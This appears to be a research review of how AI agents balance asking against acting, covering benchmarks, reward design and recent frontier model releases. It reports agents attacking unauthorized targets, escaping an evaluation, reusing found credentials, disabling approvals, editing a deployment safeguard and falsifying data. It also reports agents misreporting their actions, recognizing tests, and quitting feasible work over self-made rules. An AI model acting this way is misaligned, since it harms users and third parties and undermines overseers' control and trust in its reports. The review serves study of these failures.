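Vague targets caused the most errors. When the request named a unique object, 67.9% of actions were correct, compared with only 8.6% when several objects fitted the description equally well. Agents still acted in 59.5% of the runs with vague targets, not far below the 70.9% when the object was clear. With a chance of error above 90%, an agent following the ask-or-act rule would ask first in nearly every case where a mistake takes longer to repair than to prevent. Almost a third of actions crossed a boundary even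 when the request named the object fully, so vague targets don't explain every error.

Cues about how much damage an action could do had little effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system and 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. Under the rule, a larger *C* should make an agent ask more. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, while a dangerous setting doesn't point to a missing fact. This is plausible, but the cue was also fairly weak, because it changed only the wording of the request and not the system the agent could inspect.

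The models were small or are now old, and they ran without an approval step. Each task had only one accepted solution, so some of the violations may have been defensible choices. These results are therefore better evidence of what makes agents guess than of how often current agents guess.

### Gaps that an agent can't see

An agent can ask about missing information only if it notices that the information is missing. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 tasks and ran them with five models in four harnesses, three times each. They scored every run against the original, complete task.

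| Information missing from the request | Completed the task | Kept all constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agent usually failed to finish when the goal was missing. When a constraint was missing, it finished as often as before but violated that constraint nearly every time. The benchmark had removed the constraint and still scored the agent against it, so these violations weren't disobedience. A cautious agent might have guessed some of the constraints, such as not opening files that contain credentials, but not all of them.

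Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average result on the complete task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. The 3.2% figure implies that agents asked in roughly 4% of the runs with missing constraints. Agents could see when they had no goal, but they had no sign that a constraint was missing, so an agent applying the ask-or-act rule would have put *p* close to zero. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state first what an agent may do and which data it may open.

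### Needless questions, early stops and literal readings

Agents also ask when they don't need to. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, uses a judge to look for repeated questions, questions the prompt already answers, and sets of three or more questions that bring too little improvement. *EA-Bench* (2026) gives examples of agents asking for information they already had. In one task, the agent asked which of his addresses Grant had confirmed for a purchase, although the file stated it. The agent completed the task, so a pass rate wouldn't have shown that the question was unnecessary.

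*PersonaCUABench* (2026) measured how common this is among agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Of the 609 questions that all models asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Some of the 53% may have been wanted rather than needless, because some users had asked to review actions first, and the agents' questions to them were mostly requests for confirmation. The agents also asked too little. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked questions in more than 5% of information tasks, where most of the omitted requirements were.

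An agent that stops without asking can be worse than one that asks a needless question, because the user gets neither a result nor a question to answer. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, Codex-5.1-mini ended 25.7% of its OpenCode runs this way, often with only a plan or a dry run. In the Codex harness, it did so in 18.6% of runs and asked three times as many questions. The researchers suspect that the Codex harness makes it easier for the model to ask, but they didn't test this.

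Some apparent stops are caused by the way a model is tested. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta gave four chat models 400 prompts that were vague, contradictory or nonsensical. Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to produce a run of refusals on the ambiguous prompts. The run disappeared in a repeat test that used a separate conversation for each prompt, so the refusals were probably a reaction to the earlier exchanges. The more common fault, answering when the prompt needed clarification, remained in the repeat test.

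Reading a request too literally can also make an agent do too much. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* gave agents 200 reports of bugs that were already fixed. Read literally, the request is to change the code, but the user presumably wants working software, which they already have. Five recent models in four harnesses proposed unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first reduced the problem, but it also made them leave the code alone when a bug was only partly fixed.

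### Scoring both mistakes together

Most benchmarks record only whether the agent reached the right result, so an agent that guesses correctly scores the same as one that asks first. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents using websites on a person's behalf succeeded in 78 of 112 runs with an ambiguous request. In 69 of those successes, the agent chose an item while at least two interpretations were still possible. BFCL, a public leaderboard for tool use, includes turns with missing information but gives no credit for asking for it. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) found that scoring those turns changes how the models rank.

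Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, count missed and needless questions in one score. Their 300 tasks involve writing software or database queries, and most have three to five gaps that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing. A query might ask for "quick pit stops", for instance, without defining quick. The agent can put questions to a simulated person, who answers only if the question concerns one of the gaps. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asks about, precision is the share of its questions that concern a gap, and the score combines them:

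$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them useful, has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The results for database queries were:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Tasks passed with full information | Tasks passed when it had to ask |
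|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 86.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 90.7% | 39.3% |

The GPT models mostly failed by not asking. Gemini found far more of the gaps, but nearly two thirds of its questions were not about a gap. On software tasks, no model asked about more than 36.2% of the gaps or passed more than 9.4% of the tasks.

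The fall in tasks passed makes the agents' judgment look worse than it is, because one missed gap is enough to fail a task. Small misses add up as they do with long lists of instructions, so an agent with a 60% chance of noticing each of four gaps would notice all four only about 13% of the time. Ask-F1 ignores the stakes, so a missed question about a deletion counts the same as one about a variable name, whereas the ask-or-act rule would weigh them very differently.

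All these tasks require the agent to ask questions, so they can't show whether it would act on a clear request without asking. *CLEAT* (2026) reports results for both clear and vague requests. Its trained agent asked questions on 85.6% of the vague requests and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all requests. An agent that always asked would score 100% on the first measure but get every clear request wrong.

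HiL-Bench also provides some evidence about when agents should ask. When Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions but couldn't inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss gaps that appear only once it begins to work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that benchmarks of long tasks generally don't vary the point at which the agent can ask.

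### Training agents to ask well

Training could easily teach an agent not to ask. If a task gives a reward of 1 for a correct result and nobody is there to answer questions, a guess with probability *p* of being wrong gets an average reward of 1 − *p*, while stopping to ask gets nothing. Guessing therefore gets more reward on average unless the guess is certain to be wrong. Ji and colleagues similarly argue that rewarding completion encourages the bias toward action they observed.

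Trinh and colleagues instead rewarded the questions themselves. In reinforcement learning, each question that concerned a gap earned 0.3 and each irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. At the end, the agent earned a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. If a question has a chance *h* of concerning a gap, its immediate reward is positive on average when

$$0.3h - 0.1(1-h) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad h > 0.25$$

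The agent gains from asking even if almost three in four of its questions are useless, and the final reward means it can gain with even fewer useful ones. Trinh and colleagues made the reward for a useful question larger than the penalty for a useless one to encourage the model to explore. A developer whose users dislike interruptions could raise the penalty. At 0.3, for example, half the questions would have to be useful for the agent to break even, before counting the final reward.

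The training improved both recall and precision for Qwen3 32B, and the model passed more tasks. Training only on database queries also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests the model learned something general about noticing gaps, although each test used only 30 tasks.

The balance between the rewards matters a great deal. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* describes a similar experiment on ProactiveBench, which shows models images they can't interpret without help, such as an object hidden behind a block. When correct answers earned a higher reward than requests for help, two small models outperformed all 22 that the researchers had tested before. When the rewards were equal, a model asked for help constantly and its accuracy fell to 5.4%. These were image tasks, but an agent with a badly balanced reward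 could also learn to ask constantly.

Even a relevant question is useless if the user can't answer it, so *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask for information that affects the result of a software task and that the user is likely to have. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports that a system of several cooperating agents asked few questions on simple coding problems and more on complex ones. This fits the ask-or-act rule if wrong guesses are more likely or do more harm on complex problems.

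### An offhand remark taken as an instruction

Sometimes the agent doesn't realize there is anything to ask. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) describes running machine learning experiments with Claude. When he made an offhand remark or noted a question for later, Claude would silently change many variables in the next run. He then had to discover the changes and repeat the experiment. A researcher should usually change one variable at a time in order to tell which change caused the result.

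Claude was both too obedient and took too much initiative. It treated a passing remark as an order, then made changes that even a generous reading of the remark didn't cover, and didn't report them. Training the model to follow instructions more strictly might have made it worse at telling remarks from orders. Breunig wrote a skill that told the agent to freeze the variables and test one change at a time, and says this largely solved the problem. He saw similar behaviour from GPT and GLM models.

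Breunig's account is one practitioner's report, and it needs the same caution as the claims he criticizes. He complains that people who accuse Claude of sabotaging their work offer screenshots instead of full logs or repeatable experiments.

He cites *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that supports part of it. *XYEval* took tasks from six existing benchmarks and added a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as "I think the issue is in" followed by the wrong file. The suggestion was never a firm request, so the original solution remained correct. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, GPT-5.5's from 76.5% to 58.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 67.9% to 61.7%. In one log, an agent wrote that it had to follow the suggestion "even if I have reservations".

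In simulated customer service conversations, the agents often noticed the flaw, and they expressed disagreement in their reasoning in 92.1% of cases on average. But the three Gemini models never told the user about the flaw in 23% to 34% of the cases where they had recognized it. Better detection of unclear or mistaken requests would not have been enough for these agents, because they also needed to tell users what they had noticed.

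Wu and colleagues' results make it more believable that an agent would give too much weight to a casual remark. The study didn't measure whether the agent would also change unrelated variables. Every added suggestion was deliberately wrong, so an agent could ignore all suggestions without lowering its score on this test, but it would be a poor assistant to a user whose suggestions are usually good.

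Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, reports that Anthropic spokesman Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the sabotage complaints to excessive caution, and said that in long tasks the model can stick to rules it has made up itself.

The ask-or-act rule would have favoured asking in Breunig's case. If repeating a run takes four hours and answering "Should I change this now or note it for later?" takes two minutes, asking saves time on average when the chance of error is above 0.8%. But an agent that mistakes a remark for an order sees no reason to ask. It would be safer for the agent to list every changed variable before each long run, so that the user could catch a mistake the agent had missed.

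## Whether newer frontier models trade one for the other

Successive frontier models have so far given mixed evidence on whether instruction following and initiative improve together or at each other's expense. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, stays within its authorized scope far more reliably than its predecessor in most of the company's tests, but it is more likely to stop and ask. OpenAI then shelved the next version, which gave up less easily but overstepped more. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is more capable than earlier Claude models but more often abandons work it could finish.

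### What would count as a trade-off

Suppose a company releases three models in turn and measures each one's follow rate and unaided completion, the share of tasks it finishes without asking the user anything. The figures are invented.

| Release | Follow rate | Unaided completion |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 60% |
| Second | 80% | 75% |
| Third | 92% | 78% |

Between the first two releases, the follow rate fell by 10 points and completion rose by 15. The third model beats both of the others on both measures, so the second model's lower follow rate doesn't prove that improving one measure must worsen the other. The company may have used poor training data for the second model, or never checked its follow rate.

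A precise definition has to hold the developer's means fixed. Let *S* be the set of all pairs (*f*, *c*) of follow rate and completion that a developer could reach with a given base model, budget, body of data and harness. A model at (*f*, *c*) faces a trade-off if no other pair in *S* is at least as good on both measures:

$$\nexists\,(f', c') \in S \setminus \{(f, c)\} \ \text{ with } \ f' \ge f \ \text{ and } \ c' \ge c$$

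If the two measures trade off, any change that raises one must lower the other. A limit is a stronger claim, because it means that no developer can reach certain combinations of scores by any method. The third model disproves the claim that nobody can combine 90% with 75%, but a limit may still exist at higher scores.

An improvement on both measures doesn't rule out a trade-off either. Suppose the company could have given instructions less weight when it trained the third model, which would have lowered the follow rate from 92% to 86% and raised completion from 78% to 84%. Both versions beat the second model on both measures, but the company gave up six points of completion for six points of follow rate.

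Researchers would have to train one model several times to find this trade-off, changing only the weight on instructions and testing every version on the same tasks in the same harness. Fu and colleagues' experiment with limits on answer length came close to this, but only for a small maths model. Comparing commercial releases can refute a supposed limit, but it can't show how much of one quality a developer gave up for the other, because the releases differ in many ways at once.

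### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's most prominent result comes from a test it built after its agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test uses hard problems from ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI hid a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which the agent was not authorized to attack. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get the second flag in 48.2% of runs and Astra in none. Both models ran without production safeguards.

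OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives Sol's rate as 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. According to a footnote in the announcement, its scores are the maximum at any effort. If that means each model's best result, it could explain the lower figure. The table shows this test and four others from the system card.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
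|---|---|---|---|
| Second flag | Attacking the unauthorized target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Blocked command | Retrying or evading after a safety monitor refuses | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings | Working around a barrier such as an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Office and browser tasks | Causing harm such as an unauthorized purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Message board | Following improper instructions from other agents | 52% | 0% |

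These are large improvements, and OpenAI can't have trained Astra directly on the tests with blocked commands and warnings, because it built them after training had finished. OpenAI says it built no training environment to match the second flag, although its training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks.

An agent that stopped immediately would get a perfect score on all five tests, because they measure how often an agent oversteps and not whether it finishes the job. In the test with blocked commands, ending the task is one of the accepted responses. The results therefore don't show whether Astra achieved its lower rates partly by giving up more easily. On the problems with the second flag, Astra reached the authorized flag only 1.3% of the time, though OpenAI had picked problems that were close to impossible.

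OpenAI added caveats to the results on September 9, six days after the release. It said that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere, and that readers should also consider the failures that remain and signs that the model recognizes tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, makes the same claim of better alignment without these caveats.

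A written policy had almost as much effect on the office and browser tasks as the new model did. When OpenAI gave Sol a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when it must get the user's approval, the rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. Unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The policy is on by default, so users would notice a much smaller difference between the two models than the one measured without it.

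### Whether Astra finishes less

Other tests suggest that Astra's restraint did not greatly reduce how much work it completed. OpenAI also ran its office and browser tasks on three Claude models, using the same generic harness for every model and leaving out the protections that its own products normally add. The table compares the results with those from two coding benchmarks in the same announcement.

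| Model | Harmful outcomes | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | 44.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | 52.6% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | 55.8% | 67.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 57.9% | 74.1% |

The models that caused less harm also did better on Terminal-Bench, in the same order. If every model had faced the same strict trade-off, the order should have been reversed. DeepSWE shows no clear pattern. But there are only five models, and they differ in far more than how cautious they are. OpenAI also designed the safety test and trained the model that did best on it. The most likely explanation is that both companies made their models less harmful and more capable over time, which wouldn't show what either company could have achieved by focusing on only one of those goals.

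Even benchmarks of completed work don't perfectly isolate differences between models. On FrontierCode, another coding test, OpenAI gave Astra a message telling it to avoid unrelated cleanup and read the project's instructions, much like the message it receives in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI says it didn't tune the message for the test, but part of such a result is still due to the message rather than the model.

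The clearest sign of a tradeoff is in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers. It says Astra follows instructions better than earlier OpenAI models and is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. This can make Astra stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. The guide doesn't report how often this happens, but it treats unnecessary requests for approval as common enough to warrant several suggested prompts for preventing them.

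The guide also says that Astra is more sensitive to skills and to files such as AGENTS.md. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill can make it pause early, so better instruction following can cause needless stops. Suppose a project's AGENTS.md contains a forgotten line from two years ago, "ask before changing anything in the login folder". A model that tends to overlook such files fixes the login test right away, while a more attentive one stops to ask. The attentive model is following the file, but the developer might still prefer the other one, even though it would also tend to overlook a rule that matters.

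Astra still takes initiative in some ways. OpenAI says it tends to run broader tests than a small coding task needs, without being asked. It delegates less to other agents than some developers want. The launch announcement describes a compromise in Codex, where Astra can ask a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions unless the decision is consequential.

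Asking more questions would lower Astra's unaided completion even if every question were justified. For example, a developer with two failing login tests who asks for a fix to "the" failing test would probably welcome a question, but Sol might guess correctly without asking and score higher on unaided completion. To know whether Astra lost something, we would need to count necessary and unnecessary questions separately.

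### How Astra behaves on ordinary work

Most of the tests above put agents under unusual pressure. To get closer to normal use, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had both models write a new one, while another model simulated the results of their tool calls. A monitor then rated the behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

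Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above (0.135% of tasks) and Astra received 34 (0.063%). If the flags are independent, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and the true reduction is probably between 30% and 70%. Flags at levels 1 and 2, which more often involve overstated confidence or success, fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra. Even Sol's rate of serious flags was far below the rates of about one in five that SNARE and AuthorizationBench found, but those benchmarks were designed to tempt agents and also count much milder oversteps.

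The monitor relies on the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. Some of the improvement could therefore be a fall in detection. To explain all of the improvement, the monitor would have to catch Astra's serious misbehaviour only about 47% (34/73) as often as Sol's. Such a large drop seems implausible for highly destructive actions, since OpenAI's tests suggest that these can usually be detected without any reasoning. It is less implausible for subtler misbehaviour.

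The flagged cases resemble the overeager actions that the benchmarks look for. When one user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Another user wanted an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks and merge the changes. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

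A third case is harder to judge. The user asked for emergency changes and told Astra to deploy them directly from an unreviewed branch. The deployment script only accepted the main branch, so Astra edited it to allow an exception. The monitor counted this as serious misbehaviour, but the user had asked for a deployment that the script didn't permit. Astra should have pointed this out before changing the safeguard, though refusing outright would also have gone against an explicit request.

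Results from outside tests are less favourable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) simulated difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects, for example by contributing malicious code under a false identity, in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. As in the smaller OverEager-Gen experiment, stating the scope prevented nearly all of the overstepping.

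UK AISI examined a subset of runs and found that Astra considered its scope in every one. It often tried to ask the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. This falls short of OpenAI's announcement, which describes Astra waiting for the user before a consequential decision.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that UK AISI also found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out these simulated attacks, the opposite of what OpenAI's own tests found. One possible reason is that overstepping takes skill as well as willingness. For example, a hypothetical older model might attempt an unauthorized attack in 30% of runs and succeed in a fifth of those attempts, so it would carry out an attack in 6% of runs. If its successor attempted one in only 20% of runs but succeeded in 90% of those attempts, it would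 carry out an attack in 18% of runs, three times as often. As models get better at completing such attacks, they have to attempt them less often just to keep the user equally safe.

### Tests that a model recognizes

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In OpenAI's simulation of Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI compared only tasks where neither model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can notice a test without writing it down, and Astra can do more than its predecessors without written reasoning.

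The problem was worse in tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. In one test, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But 50.6% of Astra's samples at maximum reasoning effort included a statement that it was being evaluated. Apollo had only three days to test, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions are not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

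Recognizing a test can make a model look worse as well as better. Astra often considered that UK AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only targets that it knew to be fake, the 12% overstates the danger. However, UK AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers acted out of scope after wrongly concluding that real systems were simulated. An agent that takes more risks when it believes a system is simulated will eventually mistake a real system for a simulated one.

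### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's cancelled release looks most like the first two models in the invented example. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays the report, the model was better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. But it could also continue without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used external tools or services even when this might be unsafe.

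*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." Jain also told the Journal that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Given Jain's role, these statements are good evidence that OpenAI finds the two goals compete, but they aren't evidence that the conflict is unavoidable. OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the regression, which suggests that it hadn't knowingly given up one quality for the other.

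One part of the regression doesn't fit a simple trade between persistence and restraint. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done, and OpenAI considered it more deceptive than its predecessor. Persistence doesn't require false reports, since an agent can work through every obstacle and still report honestly, but training that rewards results without checking the reports could encourage both. OpenAI published no figures with these remarks, so readers can't tell how much persistence the model gained or how much restraint it lost.

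On September 20, an agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI told reporters that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint.

OpenAI has since released smaller models in the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but GPT-6 Astra is still at the top of the range. The advice about initiative in OpenAI's developer guide is based on behaviour observed in Astra, and OpenAI tells developers to check it against whichever model they use. OpenAI doesn't say there whether the 6.1 models overstep more or less than Astra.

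### Claude models since Opus 4

Anthropic described Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as more willing than earlier models to take initiative. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. (Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.) The overall level doesn't help much here because it also covers deception and cooperation with misuse. It could stay the same while overeager actions became rarer and another kind of misbehaviour became more common.

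OpenAI's office and browser test compares successive Claude models more directly. Harmful outcomes fell from 18.3% for Fable 5 to 11.5% for Opus 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. All three models took the same test in the same harness, and OpenAI, as a competitor, had little reason to favor them. As with Astra, though, a model could have lowered its rate by stopping more often.

The next model, Mythos 5.2, stopped more often. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives figures from Anthropic's system card for the model. In repeated coding tests, Mythos 5.2 left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of sessions of medium and high difficulty, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, it quit without running an experiment in 63% of sessions. Kowalski (2026) gives the same figure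 in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*.

Lack of ability is an unlikely cause. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, considered an early version of Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, according to an assessment quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Anthropic reports that the model solved most of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of academic work. The version METR received was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so the comparison isn't exact.

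Many users suspected a deliberate cause, and in late November 2026 some accused Claude of sabotaging long machine learning projects. They had reason to be suspicious because Anthropic had secretly weakened Fable 5's answers to some requests about developing large language models when it launched the model in June. It withdrew this measure after two days and later called the secrecy a mistake. Breunig also quotes the announcement of Fable 5.2, in which Anthropic says that training limited the model's progress in specific skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving model architectures. Anthropic says this did not affect ordinary agentic coding or traditional machine learning research.

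Anthropic instead blames some of the unfinished tasks on Claude's habit of sticking too strictly to rules it made up. According to the iXBT article, Anthropic saw this in its own work and in models without the latest training changes, including Opus 5.5. If so, the limits on research skills can't be the only cause. They might still have contributed to the 63%, since those sessions were about research, but the coding figures are harder to explain by those limits.

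Suppose that early in the login task, the agent decides not to edit any authentication code without confirmation. Fifty steps later, it finds the faulty comparison in that code and stops because of its own rule, even though the developer asked for this repair. The agent has shown too little initiative, but not because it followed the user's instructions more closely. If the developer then tells it to make the edit and it still refuses, it has also become worse at following instructions, so this fault is not a trade-off between initiative and instruction following.

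This also makes the fault easier to repair without giving anything up. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises users to have Claude review the rules it has set for itself and drop those it no longer needs, while the company works on a correction for future versions. In follow-up tests, changes to the instructions and the harness could also reduce early stops. Breunig warns that a model's explanation of its behaviour proves very little, because the model will usually apologize even for a good decision. That matters less when Claude reviews its rules, since the fix only requires the model to discard the rule and carry on.

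### Whether the conflict is unavoidable

Even if particular releases have avoidable faults, there is an argument that the underlying conflict will remain:

1. Requests are incomplete, so an agent has to infer much of what the user wants.
2. To do this, it needs an idea of the user's purpose that goes beyond the text.
3. Sometimes that idea will suggest that the text itself is wrong.
4. An agent that trusts its inference enough to fill the gaps will therefore sometimes override what the user wrote.

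The first two steps are hard to dispute. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. The third is also true in many cases, because users make mistakes. The fourth doesn't follow. An agent could infer freely where the text is silent and defer to the text where it speaks. If *T* is the set of actions that the text permits and *U*(*a*) is the agent's estimate of how well action *a* serves the user, such an agent chooses

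$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in T} U(a)$$

Better inference improves *U* and helps the agent choose among the permitted actions, but it never adds a forbidden action to *T*. The agent that may not change the public interface can use its full ability to find another repair. If there isn't one, it reports this and leaves the decision to the developer. It will finish fewer tasks than an agent that ignores the rule, but that is a result of the rule the developer chose to impose.

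UK AISI's experiment suggests that a frontier model can come close to this. When the text addressed internet access more explicitly, Astra almost always deferred to it. But where the text gave no instruction, Astra's own inference led it to attack other people's software in 12% of runs. The reply is therefore incomplete, because the agent also has to infer which unmentioned actions the user would forbid.

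It is also not always clear whether the text settles what an agent should do. In the emergency deployment, the user's request conflicted with the script's restriction, so Astra could not resolve the matter by deferring to the text. A user may also phrase a guess as a fact, and an agent that defers to every sentence will follow the guess even when it is wrong, as agents often did in *XYEval*. Wu and colleagues found that a system instruction warning agents about such wrong suggestions helped only partly.

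Newer models may nonetheless be getting better at telling suggestions from orders. In the customer service part of *XYEval*, every model received suggestions based on the same kinds of wrong belief, which human experts had designed. The suggestions lowered the score of Gemini 3.5 Flash by 37.2% and that of the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash by 26.5%. Without the suggestions, the newer model scored 91.4% and the older one 85.6%. On these tasks, then, the newer model was less easily misled and no less useful. However, on SWE-bench Verified the suggestions lowered its score slightly more than the older model's, while on the harder SWE-bench Pro they did not lower its score. Wu and colleagues doubt that greater capability alone will solve the problem.

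In all these cases, an agent must be able to tell authorized steps from unauthorized ones. A trade-off arises when that ability is imperfect. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 steps, the user would object to 50 of them, and the agent stops to ask whenever a step seems doubtful.

| Agent | Unauthorized steps it stops at | Authorized steps it stops at | Oversteps | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
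| Original | 90% | 10% | 5 | 95 |
| Same agent, made more cautious | 98% | 30% | 1 | 285 |
| Agent with better judgment | 98% | 5% | 1 | About 48 |

Making the original agent more cautious prevents four oversteps and adds 190 needless stops. The trade-off is steep because most steps are harmless, so even a small rate of false alarms produces many interruptions. Better judgment reduces both oversteps and needless stops. Astra's lower rates of overstepping could come from more caution, better judgment, or both. OpenAI describes a model that oversteps less but also stops too often, which suggests that at least some of the change was extra caution.

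Better judgment can't remove the conflict entirely, because two people can write the same request in the same project and want different things. Suppose 70% of developers who ask for a fix to "the failing login test" mean the website test and 30% mean the mobile app test. If nothing else distinguishes them, an agent that never asks will be wrong at least 30% of the time, while one that always asks will interrupt the 70% for whom its best guess was right. Breunig expects this to become a bigger problem as models grow more proactive, since users will have to spell out anything that differs from a model's defaults. He suspects that engineers at the AI companies rarely notice, because they help to set those defaults. But this conflict between guessing and interrupting arises where the user left something out, so it gives an agent no reason to break a rule that the user wrote down.

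## How developers set the balance

No default suits every user, so developers need ways to change how much initiative a trained model takes. AI companies publish policies that describe the behaviour they train for, and teams that build products on the models write prompts. Policies and prompts only make an action more or less likely. The harness can block an action whatever the model writes, but only if somebody foresaw the action and could describe it in terms a program can check.

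### Written policies

OpenAI added its main rules for agents to the Model Spec in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compares an agent to a consultant with a client and says the agent may act only if the user has agreed, explicitly or implicitly, to the actions, sub-goals and costs involved.

In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) wants the agent and the user to share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must pause. A product can set this scope in advance, for example through an option that applies code edits automatically. The agent can also propose a scope. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant first confirms the main terms: three nights near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000, and all bookings finished within 24 hours. A single answer from the user then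 covers the flights, hotel and transfers.

Once the scope is set, the agent must keep to it, even if a step outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. If the agent can't finish within the scope, or if a broader scope would give a much better result, it should tell the user and ask. Under this rule, it doesn't matter whether the agent was right that nobody needed the old credentials file. The agent still has some discretion, because a scope can be implicit. It has to judge whether installing a new package is part of the login fix, and the rule applies only if it decides that it isn't.

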